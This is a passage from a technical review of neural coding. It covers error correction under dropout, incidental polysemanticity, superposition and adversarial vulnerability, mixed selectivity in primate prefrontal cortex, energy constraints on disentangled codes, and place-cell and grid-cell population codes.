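A real layer could only approach 0.8C. If 200 of 1,000 neurons are spare, dropout removes more than 200 in nearly half of all cases, leaving too few for the message. With 240 spare neurons, this happens in about one case in a thousand. The theorem also doesn't provide a method for repairing the message using only weighted sums and activation functions, as a layer must.

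Marshall and Kirchner tested whether a network can learto preserve information despite noise. They trained a very deep network with dropout on the single task of preserving part of its input. They then estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer, which is the number of bits of information about the input that the layer's activity carries. After training, this information no longer decayed exponentially with depth.

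The experiment shows that error correction is learnable when a network is trained for nothing else. It doesn't show that networks learn it while classifying images or predicting text, and it doesn't identify the code. The network may have used copies of single-feature neurons, mixtures of features, or both. The estimates themselves come from a second trained network, which adds some uncertainty. (Marshall and Kirchner also looked for signs of redundancy in the covariance spectra of image networks, the subject of a later section.)

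### Three labels for three codes

Marshall and Kirchner's argument about noise uses three labels that don't match the terms used so far:

| Their label | Inputs and activity patterns | Effect of dropout | Equivalent in the earlier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | one-to-one, no overlap | loses information | local code without copies |
| Polysemantic | one-to-one, with overlap | can recover | distributed code with redundancy |
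| Superposition | one-to-many | loses information | code with no spare capacity |

Redundancy protects the "polysemantic" code, and redundancy doesn't depend on whether neurons respond to several features. The four-neuron binary code for sixteen coloured shapes has polysemantic neurons but no redundancy, so it can't correct any errors. A local code with three copies of each neuron has only monosemantic neurons and still works if any two neurons are lost.

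A code in superposition can also be redundant. In the earlier example of a million on-off features in 10,000 neurons, a threshold of 0.5 separated active features, which read about 1, from inactive ones, which read about 0. If dropout removes a fifth of the neurons, the readings become about 0.8 and 0, with interference still around 0.03, so the same threshold works. The layer has room for this redundancy because specifying which ten of the million features are active takes only about 178 bits, far less than 10,000 neurons can hold.

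### Does noise require shared neurons?

Marshall and Kirchner conclude that noise discourages a monosemantic code. That holds if "monosemantic" means one neuron per feature, because dropout would then regularly delete whole features. But a network can protect a feature by copying its neuron. With a dropout rate of D = 0.2 and three copies, all three are dropped together in only 0.8 percent of cases. Noise therefore does not by itself require unrelated features to share neurons.

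A stronger argument for sharing is that copying uses more neurons than necessary. Suppose a layer has to protect the values of two features, x₁ and x₂, against the loss of any one neuron. Copying takes four neurons. Three are enough if they hold x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, since any two of these determine both values. The third neuron responds to both features, even if they are unrelated.

The saving grows with the number of values. If ten values have three neurons each, 30 in total, dropout with D = 0.2 deletes all three neurons of at least one value in about 8 percent of cases. A mixed code can instead use 15 neurons, each holding a different weighted sum of all ten values. With suitable weights, the values can be recovered from any ten surviving neurons, which give ten equations in ten unknowns. Fewer than ten survive in only about 6 percent of cases.

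However, the mixed code is much harder to decode, because its decoder has to solve different equations depending on which neurons are missing. If the values can't be negative, a decoder for three copies only has to take the largest. ReLU neurons can compute this because the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a).

With a linear decoder whose weights are fixed, mixing may bring no benefit at all. Consider two features and four neurons. The copying code gives each feature two neurons, while the mixed code uses the directions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Each decoder averages the relevant neurons with the appropriate signs and divides by 0.8 to compensate for the average loss. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the mean squared errors are:

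| Code | Error for first feature | Error for second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mixed | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The totals are also equal for any other values of the two features. Mixing only spreads the error over more features. If training minimised the fourth power of the error instead, the mixed code's loss in this example would be about half that of the copies. The reason is the same as in the July 2026 network, where this loss also favoured spreading errors. So whether noise favours polysemantic neurons depends on the decoder and the loss function.

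Noise may also reduce superposition. In the *Superposition as Lossy Compression* experiment mentioned earlier, dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half in small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. The networks had to determine, for each of three groups of four bits, whether the number of ones was odd. The proposed explanation is that redundancy uses up capacity, because a layer has room for fewer features if each one needs more neurons. Narrow networks lost the most features, as this explanation predicts. But accuracy fell too, so some features may have disappeared because the networks stopped solving parts of the task. The experiment also did not measure how many neurons each feature used.

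### Sharing by accident

Features can also share a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. They studied a version of the toy model without biases and with at least as many neurons (m) as features (n). The training objective included a penalty λ on the absolute values of the weights, and every training input had exactly one active feature.

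At the start of training, each feature has random weights to all the neurons. Training increases a weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Ignoring interference, a weight wᵢₖ from feature i to neuron k therefore grows only if

|wᵢₖ| > λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²).

Weights below a threshold shrink and those above it grow. As the length of the feature's direction approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one whose weight was largest at the start.

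The chance that two given features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron is 1/m. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, we should expect roughly n²/(2m) collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so each feature would activate the other's output. This interference drives the weaker feature off the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs and the features form an antipodal pair. The output ReLU separates them, so nothing pushes them apart. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

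n² / (4m).

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons fitted this formula well. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest layer and four in the widest. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature. Widening a layer is therefore an inefficient way to remove incidental polysemanticity, since 10,000 features would require 25 million neurons.

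Shi and colleagues report that noise can preserve such shared neurons in the same way as the penalty, and that Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained models. So noise can contribute to polysemanticity even if the network doesn't use an efficient error-correcting code.

The formula depends on two favourable conditions. First, no two features were ever active together, so they could share a neuron without interfering. If they sometimes occurred together, their values would partly cancel, and separating them would reduce the loss. Second, the hidden neurons could take negative values, which a ReLU layer does not allow. The first condition may hold approximately in real networks, where many pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but the formula hasn't been shown to apply to those networks.

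Polysemantic neurons could therefore result from a shortage of neurons, from rotation, from redundancy or from chance. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers have not measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

### Correcting interference between layers

Interference can act like noise too. When a layer computes many ANDs with shared neurons, each result is slightly wrong, and the next layer uses these results as inputs. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six layers, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

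The error-correcting layers that Hänni and colleagues place between computing layers prevent this. They rely on features being either 0 or 1, so that a reading of 0.1 or 0.9 must contain an error. Two ReLU neurons can round a reading y with the function

2 ReLU(y − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(y − 3/4).

A pair of neurons can round a feature's reading to exactly 0 if it is at most 1/4 and to exactly 1 if it is at least 3/4. But giving every feature its own pair would defeat the purpose of superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that instead uses a random code with weights of −1, 0 and 1, so that shared neurons can do the rounding.

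If the interference is already of order 1/√m, such a layer reduces it further, by a factor that is a power of log m. This is enough to keep errors under control through a deep circuit for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Adler and Shavit instead use layers that recover each on-off value exactly and encode it again, so no error accumulates.

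Neither method carries over directly to graded features. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, 0.9 may be correct, and rounding it would introduce an error. An error-correcting code needs patterns that never occur in valid messages, and a feature that can take any value doesn't provide them on its own.

Trained networks show some evidence of interference correction, but not of the complete construction. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Elhage and colleagues, who trained a small network to output the absolute values of its inputs. One feature wrongly excited an unrelated output, and another neuron inhibited that output strongly enough to make its total input negative. The output's ReLU then removed the error. The correction was part of the computation and did not need a separate layer.

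Hänni and colleagues cite "weak evidence" for error correction in language models from a 2023 report by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 Small. The report describes plateaus around the model's activity vectors, regions in which small changes to the activity hardly affect the output. A network that corrects errors should have such plateaus, but other networks might have them too. For example, when a ReLU neuron is far below its threshold, small changes to its input don't affect its output, whether or not those changes are errors.

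A more specific test would gradually push the activity along the direction of a known on-off feature. If the network rounds that feature, later layers should move the activity back towards its original value after small pushes, and switch it to the other value once the push is large enough. If the network is only insensitive to small pushes, the output would stay the same, but later layers would not restore the activity.

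### Adversarial examples

The corrections described so far assume that interference stays within its usual range, but an adversary can choose an input that pushes it outside that range. Suppose the directions of 1,000 features are spread evenly over 100 neurons, so that each pair overlaps by about 0.095. If we change all the feature values at random, with the squared changes summing to 0.04, the reading of any one feature typically shifts by about 0.02. A negative bias before a ReLU can easily suppress a shift of that size.

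If we know the directions, we can choose the signs of the changes so that all their contributions to one reading add up. A change of the same total length then shifts the reading by 0.63, although no single feature changes by more than about 0.06. In a layer with 1,000 neurons and no overlap, the largest shift would be 0.2. In general, the largest shift is √(n/m) times the length of the change, so the risk grows with n/m, the number of features per dimension.

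Elhage and colleagues measured their toy models' vulnerability to adversarial examples, using input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to apply this result to real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

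In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy models, each with 100 features and 20 neurons, and varied how often the features were active. Vulnerability increased with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, which might affect vulnerability directly. Gorton and Lewis expect this effect to work against their result, since inputs with fewer active features should be harder to attack.

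They then trained new models on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same feature sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison the average interference was about half as large. The models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. This result and the dip for antipodal pairs suggest that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number. A feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one other feature, so an attacker has few interfering features to combine.

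*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) connects the toy-model mechanism to attacks on classifiers. Its simplest model compresses the input linearly into a few dimensions, then scores each class along that class's direction. The most efficient input change for making class a outscore class b is the one that moves the activity furthest along the difference between their directions. If the classes' directions overlap, input features belonging to other classes can contribute to this movement.

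Shi and colleagues summarise the main tests:

- Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the predicted change, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.
- When correlations in the inputs forced independently trained models to arrange their directions alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5 to 98 percent.
- With as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

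The second result may explain why the same adversarial example often fools different networks. The third supports the claim that overlap causes the vulnerability in these models, but the researchers removed the overlap by widening the layer, which also changes the model in other ways. The paper claims only that superposition can be enough to make a model vulnerable, and leaves open whether vulnerability requires it. In vision transformers, attacks followed the interference between classes more closely as the bottleneck narrowed. This is a correlation, and it concerns the final class directions, not features in earlier layers.

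Evidence about the features inside deep networks is less consistent. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. SAEs with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because activity is easier for an SAE to reconstruct when there are fewer features and less interference. They can think of no other reason for the lower error, but another possible reason is that adversarial training concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

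*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which found mixed results in simpler networks, also examined a ResNet-18. Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The two studies used different images and measures, and neither measured interference directly. A network could represent more features without becoming more vulnerable if only a few of them could be combined to interfere with any one feature. To test whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability in a deep network, researchers would have to change the overlap between its features while keeping its width and training data the same. Gorton and Lewis note that they had no method for doing this.

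## Mixed selectivity: why brains combine variables in one neuron

A shortage of neurons, rotation, redundancy and chance can each make neurons polysemantic, even if the particular combination in a neuron is not useful. Neuroscientists have another explanation, in which the combination is useful. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, respond to combinations of variables, such as an object and the current task. This is called mixed selectivity, and its main proposed benefit is that later neurons can extract more information from the population's activity.

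### Sixteen classifications of two variables

Let a and b be variables that are each 0 or 1. For example, a might stand for which of two objects a monkey has seen, and b for which of two tasks it has to do. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of them. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to a weighted sum, such as a + 2b. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, no weighted sum matches the response. An example is ab, the logical AND of the two. An experimenter can tell linear from nonlinear mixing by measuring the response r to all four combinations and calculating the interaction:

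r(1, 1) − r(1, 0) − r(0, 1) + r(0, 0).

This is 0 for a + 2b and 1 for ab.

A later neuron can divide the four combinations into those that make it fire and those that don't in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A linear readout of one neuron for a and one for b can produce 14 of them. The exceptions are exclusive-or, where the later neuron fires if exactly one variable is 1, and its opposite. They fail for the same reason that no weights could select black circles and white triangles in the earlier example. Adding a neuron for a + 2b doesn't help, because the readout could already form that sum. Adding a neuron for ab makes all 16 readable. Exclusive-or, for instance, is

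a + b − 2ab.

The neurons for a and b place the four combinations at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The third neuron adds a third dimension to the activity and lifts one corner out of the square's plane, so a plane can now separate any group of corners from the rest.

The benefit grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten binary variables have 1,024 combinations. Ten neurons that each encode one variable place these combinations in ten dimensions, while neurons that mix the variables nonlinearly can spread them over as many as 1,023.

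### Recordings during a memory task

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed the activity of 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects in sequence, drawn from a set of four, and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, it either judged whether a new sequence matched (recognition) or picked out the two objects from a group of three by looking at them in the original order (recall). With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions. A large proportion of the neurons showed nonlinear mixing of these variables. One neuron responded mostly when object A or D appeared second, but only after object C and only in recall blocks.

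The researchers estimated the dimensionality of the activity by counting the classifications that a linear readout could learn. There are 2²⁴ ways, about 16.8 million, to assign an output of 0 or 1 to each of the 24 conditions. The researchers trained readouts on some trials, tested them on others, and took the base-2 logarithm of the estimated number of classifications that worked. As the number of neurons grew, the recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions during the delay after the second object. Simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise stayed below eight. We should expect a limit of about eight, since each of the two objects, chosen from four, adds at most three dimensions, the task adds one, and the readout's threshold adds one.

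The researchers recorded the neurons across different sessions and combined the responses. To go beyond 237 neurons, they created more by relabelling the objects, for example by treating a response to A as a response to B. They checked that this added no artificial dimensions, but part of the result is still an extrapolation from the recorded neurons.

Dimensionality also fell when the monkeys made mistakes. In the recall task, which has 12 conditions, it was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could still identify both objects on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they removed the linear part. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar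 drop in mice performing a navigation task. The correct turn depended on the exclusive-or of two cues, and each neuron in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 percent less information about it on error trials.

These results are stronger evidence of a link between nonlinear mixing and behaviour than the presence of mixing alone, but they are correlations. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that variation in task-irrelevant inputs may disrupt the mixing, but such variation could also cause errors in some other way.

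Mixing may also protect against noise, according to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. Suppose a and b each have two values. A pure code has one neuron for each value of each variable, and each active neuron has an activity of 1. A mixed code has one neuron for each combination, with an activity of √2 when active. Both codes use four neurons, and their squared activity adds up to 2. Combinations that differ in one variable are √2 apart in the pure code and 2 apart in the mixed one, so noise is less likely to turn one into the other in the mixed code. But if each variable had ten values, the pure code would need 20 neurons and the mixed code 100.

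### Discrimination and generalisation

A code should respond differently to different combinations of variables (discrimination) and similarly to noisy versions of the same combination (generalisation). In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied neurons that mix sources of information through random connections, and found that the neurons' sparseness determines the balance between discrimination and generalisation.

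A simple model shows how. Each neuron adds up randomly weighted inputs from two sources, say a shape and a colour, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold makes the code sparser. Suppose that noise leaves a correlation of 0.9 between a neuron's old and new totals, while changing the colour but not the shape leaves a correlation of 0.5. If the totals are normally distributed, the following shares of the active neurons stay active:

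| Density | Same combination, with noise | Different colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 13% |

The sparsest code separates the two colours best, but noise alone silences almost half of its active neurons. The best density therefore depends on how noisy the inputs are and how fine the distinctions have to be. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of research on the fruit fly's centre for smell memory, suggests that the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells there use a sparse but not extremely sparse code as a compromise.

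A harder form of generalisation is to apply what one has learned to a new combination of familiar variables. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measure this by training a linear decoder for one variable under some conditions and testing it under others. For two binary variables, we can train a decoder for a only on inputs with b = 0, then test it on inputs with b = 1:

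| Neurons | Readable classifications | Does the decoder for a generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 14 | yes |
| one per combination | 16 | no |
| a, b and ½ab | 16 | yes |

With one neuron per combination, the decoder learns to use two neurons that are both silent when b = 1. With the third code, it learns to use the neuron for a, and the slight distortion from ½ab does not cause errors. The decoder also generalises from b = 1 to b = 0. The third code therefore has both advantages, but exclusive-or is harder to read than a. The exclusive-or readout tolerates a disturbance of only 0.12 in the activity, compared with at least 0.5 for a.

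Bernardi and colleagues looked for such a geometry in 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of monkeys. The monkeys had learned whether to release or hold a button for each of four images, and which images led to a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, these rules changed for all four images without warning. The four images and two sets of rules, or contexts, made eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two equal groups.

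Just before an image appeared, linear decoders could read most of the 35 divisions, with an average accuracy of 70 to 75 percent depending on the area. Decoders for very few divisions generalised to conditions they had not seen. Those for the context and the previous trial's reward did so in all three areas, and those for the previous action did so in the two prefrontal areas. A model whose conditions formed a perfect box, like the undistorted square, could match the generalisation but not the accuracy over all 35 divisions, so a distorted box fits the recordings better.

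Generalisation for context was lower on error trials in all three areas, while the drop in ordinary decoding accuracy was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence that geometry matters than it may seem, because the average drops in the two prefrontal areas were almost equal (0.069 and 0.065 for generalisation, 0.063 and 0.053 for decoding), but the uncertainty was about three times as large for decoding.

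The same geometry can arise in an artificial network. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on images of the digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. In the last hidden layer, decoders generalised significantly better than chance only for these two divisions, but average decoding accuracy was 96 percent over all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four. Training had organised the activity around the two outputs while leaving the other divisions decodable.

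### Expansion and compression

Nonlinear mixing expands a few variables into more dimensions, while superposition compresses many features into fewer. As explanations of polysemantic neurons, they make different predictions:

| | Nonlinear mixing for flexible readout | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the activity | more than the number of variables | fewer than the number of features |
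| What a neuron combines | variables that matter jointly for a decision | unrelated features that rarely occur together |
| Effect of adding neurons | more combinations become readable, and mixing continues | features share neurons less |

The neuron for cats and car fronts in InceptionV1 fits superposition better than mixed selectivity. It responds to either one alone, and classifying an image rarely depends on whether both are present. But the second row is an imperfect test, because random connections also mix unrelated variables.

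The interaction can't reliably show why two features share a neuron. Klindt and colleagues use Smolensky's 1990 definition of superposition, in which the activity for two things together is the sum of the activity for each, so the interaction is zero. With nonlinear mixing, it isn't zero. However, a ReLU can produce an interaction even if the features were simply added before it. If a neuron computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − ½), each feature alone gives ½ and both together give 1½, so the interaction is ½. The features may still share the neuron only because there is no room elsewhere.

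Dimensionality is informative only if we know how many variables there are. Rigotti and colleagues knew because they had designed the task. We don't know that number for a language model, so 1,000 neurons that use all 1,000 dimensions could be expanding ten variables or compressing 10,000 features.

How we describe a neuron also depends on what we count as a feature. The "red triangle" neuron in the local code for coloured shapes is monosemantic if red triangles are a feature, but has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the variables are colour and shape. If a network's features include combinations of variables, expansion creates more features to store, which may make compression necessary. The randomly connected layer of Hänni and colleagues both expands and compresses, since it has more neurons than inputs but makes far more ANDs readable than it has neurons. So both explanations can be true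 of the same layer.

Mixed selectivity also appears in networks whose internal connections are random and fixed. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of such a network, called a reservoir network. In a test for interactions between two task variables, 99.9 percent of its 1,000 neurons showed mixed selectivity. Finding many mixed neurons is therefore weak evidence that training or evolution favoured them. High dimensionality also does not guarantee useful computation. In the simulated chains of modules in *Passing the Message*, dimensionality was unrelated to the ability to compute nonlinear functions, except in the first modules.

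*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives how adding neurons raises the measured similarity between two networks in superposition. The networks, each with m neurons, represent the same n features along independent random directions. Common similarity measures compare how alike each network's responses to pairs of inputs are. The expected similarity is about m/(m + n), so two networks with 100 neurons each and 1,000 identical features would score about 0.09. With 500 neurons each, they would score about 0.33. Rotating a layer doesn't change these scores, so a low score reflects more than the choice of axes.

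Liu and colleagues found that SAE latents were more similar between pretrained image models than the original activity was, as they would expect if the models used superposition. But their theory treats activity as a linear function of the features. Activity could also differ between two networks because they compute different nonlinear combinations of the same variables, so the comparison does not measure how much of the difference comes from each kind of mixing.

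A direct test would be to train networks of several widths on a task with known variables, some of which matter only in combination. As the networks get wider, neurons that mix variables for flexible readout should keep the useful combinations, while unrelated features should move into separate neurons if they were combined only for lack of space. The test would need a control for chance, since Lecomte and colleagues found that features can keep sharing neurons in layers with plenty of room.

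### Why energy limits favour one variable per neuron

Another theory predicts that mixing should often disappear. Biological neurons cannot have negative firing rates, and firing uses energy, measured here by mean square activity. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equally likely to be −1 or 1. If each has its own neuron, adding a constant of 1 keeps the activity nonnegative. Each neuron's activity is then 0 or 2, with a mean square of 2. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, each neuron needs a constant of √2, because both variables can lower its activity at the same time. The mean square rises to 3. Without the limit at zero, neither code would need a constant, and both would use the same energy.

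Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove a general version of this result. They assume independent variables with equal variance and the same symmetric range, nonnegative activity that is a linear function of the variables, and a fixed total variance across neurons. Under these assumptions, every code that minimises mean squared activity has at most one variable per neuron. A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the variables. The published version of this theorem contained an error, and the corrected version explicitly assumes that activity is linear in the variables. Both theorems therefore exclude nonlinear neurons such as ab, so they do not contradict the example in which a nonlinear code made combinations easier to distinguish for the same energy.

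Small linear networks trained with nonnegative activity and penalties on both activity and weights learned a separate group of neurons for each of six independent variables. Removing any of these constraints produced neurons that mixed variables. A sparsity penalty did not have the same effect as nonnegativity. In deeper networks that had to undo a nonlinear transformation of the variables, the early layers mixed the variables and the later layers separated them. This fits the idea that mixing helps with nonlinear computation and becomes unnecessary once that computation is done.

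*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether variables should have separate neurons depends mostly on whether they can take their extreme values together. They don't have to be independent. Imagine a joystick pushed left, right, forwards or backwards equally often, but never diagonally. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated, but only one is nonzero at a time. With one neuron per coordinate, each neuron needs a constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, and its mean squared activity is 1.5. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron mixes both coordinates. The constant falls to 1/√2 and the mean square to 1, so mixing requires less activity.

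Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact condition for linear codes. In one of their examples, removing a single data point changed the best code from pure to mixed. They also trained ReLU networks on images with one lit pixel. The networks had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. Their neurons separated the two variables when all combinations occurred, and mixed them increasingly as the researchers removed combinations of extreme values. Removing the diagonal of the table of combinations did not cause mixing.

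The theory might explain why grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves, shift their patterns towards rewards in some experiments but not in others. In a model by Whittington and colleagues, the patterns shifted only when objects always stayed in the same places, so that location and objects no longer varied freely.

The theory applies less broadly to artificial networks. Dorrell and colleagues assume more neurons than variables, so their result does not apply when neurons are scarce. A ReLU makes activity nonnegative and weight decay penalises large weights, but the residual stream of a transformer and the SwiGLU neurons of most current language models can take negative values. The argument about constants therefore gives little reason to expect one feature per neuron in these parts of the network.

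The monkey recordings of Bernardi and colleagues are a difficult case for the theory. All eight combinations of context, reward and action occurred, so the linear theory would predict separate neurons for the three variables, but the researchers rarely found neurons that responded to only one. This may be because the monkeys had to combine the image with the context to choose an action, which is a nonlinear computation. Whittington and colleagues suggest another reason, that an animal trained for a long time on a few types of trial can learn to recognise each type and needs separate variables only when it meets new combinations. Researchers could test this by recording the same neurons while an animal learns a task with a few fixed combinations and another that keeps introducing new ones.

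## Population codes for continuous quantities

Most of the variables in the previous section had only a few values. A quantity such as position or the length of a line of text can have many values, often too many for each to have its own neuron. Brains often represent such quantities with neurons that respond to overlapping ranges of values.

### Tuning curves

A neuron's tuning curve is its average response as a function of the quantity. A common model is the bell-shaped curve

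u(x) = A exp(−(x − c)² / (2σ²)),

where c is the value that the neuron responds to most, A is its response there, and σ is the width of the curve. Many place cells roughly fit this description. These are neurons in the hippocampus that fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

Suppose a 100 cm track has 100 place cells with peaks 1 cm apart, each with a tuning width of 5 cm and a highest average response of 10 spikes. If the cell for 40 cm fires six spikes, the animal could be at 35 cm or 45 cm. The cell for 45 cm distinguishes the two positions, because it would fire about ten spikes at 45 cm and only about one at 35 cm. Real responses also vary from trial to trial, so a decoder does better if it uses the whole population. If the noise is normally distributed, independent and equally large in every cell, the most likely position is the one that minimizes the sum of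 squared differences between the expected and observed responses.

### Fisher information and the width of tuning

Fisher information measures how precisely noisy responses can determine a quantity. For the kind of noise just described, with variance η², it is

J(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ′(x)² / η²,

where uⱼ′(x) is the slope of neuron j's tuning curve at x. If a decoder's errors average out to zero, their standard deviation is at least 1/√J(x). Because only slopes matter, a neuron tells a decoder nothing about small changes around its peak. It is most informative at a distance σ from the peak, where its curve is steepest.

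For evenly spaced bell-shaped curves that overlap well, the sum is approximately

J ≈ 0.89 A² / (η² d σ),

where d is the distance between neighbouring peaks. If the noise on the track has a standard deviation of 2 spikes, J is 4.4 per square centimetre and the smallest possible error is about 0.5 cm. The best-placed single cell could do no better than 1.6 cm.

Halving the width of the curves quadruples the squared slopes but halves the number of cells that respond, so J doubles and the error drops to 0.34 cm. In two dimensions, halving the width leaves a quarter as many cells responding, which cancels the gain from the steeper slopes. In three or more dimensions, wider curves give a smaller error. The error typically falls as 1/√N for N neurons, or as 1/N in some models where the width can also be optimised, as Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2022) note in *Random Compressed Coding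 with Neurons*.

Very narrow curves leave gaps. With a width of 0.2 cm, the nearest cells would fire only 0.4 spikes on average when the animal is midway between two peaks, far less than the noise. A decoder could then easily place the animal at the other end of the track, yet the formula for J gives a minimum error of 0.26 cm. Fisher information measures how well a decoder can distinguish neighbouring values and does not account for confusion between distant ones.

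### Place cells and grid cells

Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fire at many locations, usually in a repeating triangular pattern. *Locations in the Neocortex* defines a module as a set of grid cells whose patterns have the same scale and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Many locations produce the same activity in a module, so a decoder can't determine where the animal is from one module alone.

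Several modules together can. In one dimension, we can picture a module as a ring of neurons that take turns as the animal moves. With one position per neuron, fifteen neurons distinguish 15 positions. The same fifteen neurons in rings of 3, 5 and 7 distinguish 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. If we number the positions from 0 to 104, the active neuron in each ring gives the remainder when we divide the position by the size of the ring:

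| Position | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 67 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 73 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each row below the first differs from it by one step in one ring. A small error in the ring of 7 therefore moves the estimate from 52 to 67, and a small error in the ring of 3 moves it to 17. In a place-like code, confusing two neighbouring neurons would move the estimate by only one position.

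Mathematicians call a code of remainders a residue number system. The Chinese remainder theorem implies that its range is the product of the periods if no two of them share a factor. Adding a ring of 11 to the example would therefore raise the range from 105 positions to 1,155. *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* applies this result to grid cells.

Fiete, Burak and Brookings proposed in 2008 that grid cells work this way. According to *From A to Z*, analyses by Fiete's group suggest that the capacity of the grid code grows combinatorially as scales are added. Sreenivasan and Fiete argued in 2011 that such a code can correct errors and its accuracy can improve exponentially with the number of neurons.

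Error correction requires leaving most of the range unused. Five rings of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 neurons have 39 neurons in total and a range of 15,015 positions. Two different positions can match in three rings only if they are at least 105 apart, because the pattern across any three rings takes at least 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 positions to repeat. If the animal only occupies the first 105 positions, any two of them differ in at least three rings, so a decoder can correct an error of any size in one ring. A place-like code would need 105 neurons for the same positions and could not correct such errors. The example leaves out the small errors that real modules have all the time, often in several modules at once.

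The range also depends on the periods. Rings of 4, 5 and 6 also use fifteen neurons but distinguish only 60 positions, and three rings of 5 distinguish only five. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018) found in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* that capacity without noise is extremely sensitive to the choice of periods. With noise, this sensitivity decreases quickly as modules are added, and even random periods give nearly the best capacity for a realistic number of modules.

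Another theory works with a smaller range. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015) treats the modules as a hierarchy in which the largest period covers the whole range and each smaller one refines the estimate. Minimising the number of neurons then gives successive periods a ratio of √e (about 1.65) for idealised neurons and between 1.4 and 1.7 for realistic ones. Wei et al. report that this explains the grid structure measured in rodents. Which theory is right affects how far errors can move the estimate, because in a hierarchy an error in a fine module may move it only a short distance.

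### Precise codes with irregular tuning

Blanco Malerba and colleagues asked whether such accuracy requires regular tuning. In their model, many neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves connect through random weights to a much smaller second layer, whose neurons have irregular tuning curves with peaks in unrelated places.

If the curves in the first layer are very narrow, even neighbouring positions produce unrelated patterns in the second. A decoding error can then give a position at any distance from the true one, but errors become rare as neurons are added. With 500 positions to distinguish and responses whose variance is twice that of the noise, a standard upper bound on the chance of an error falls from 24 percent with 20 neurons to 0.02 percent with 40.

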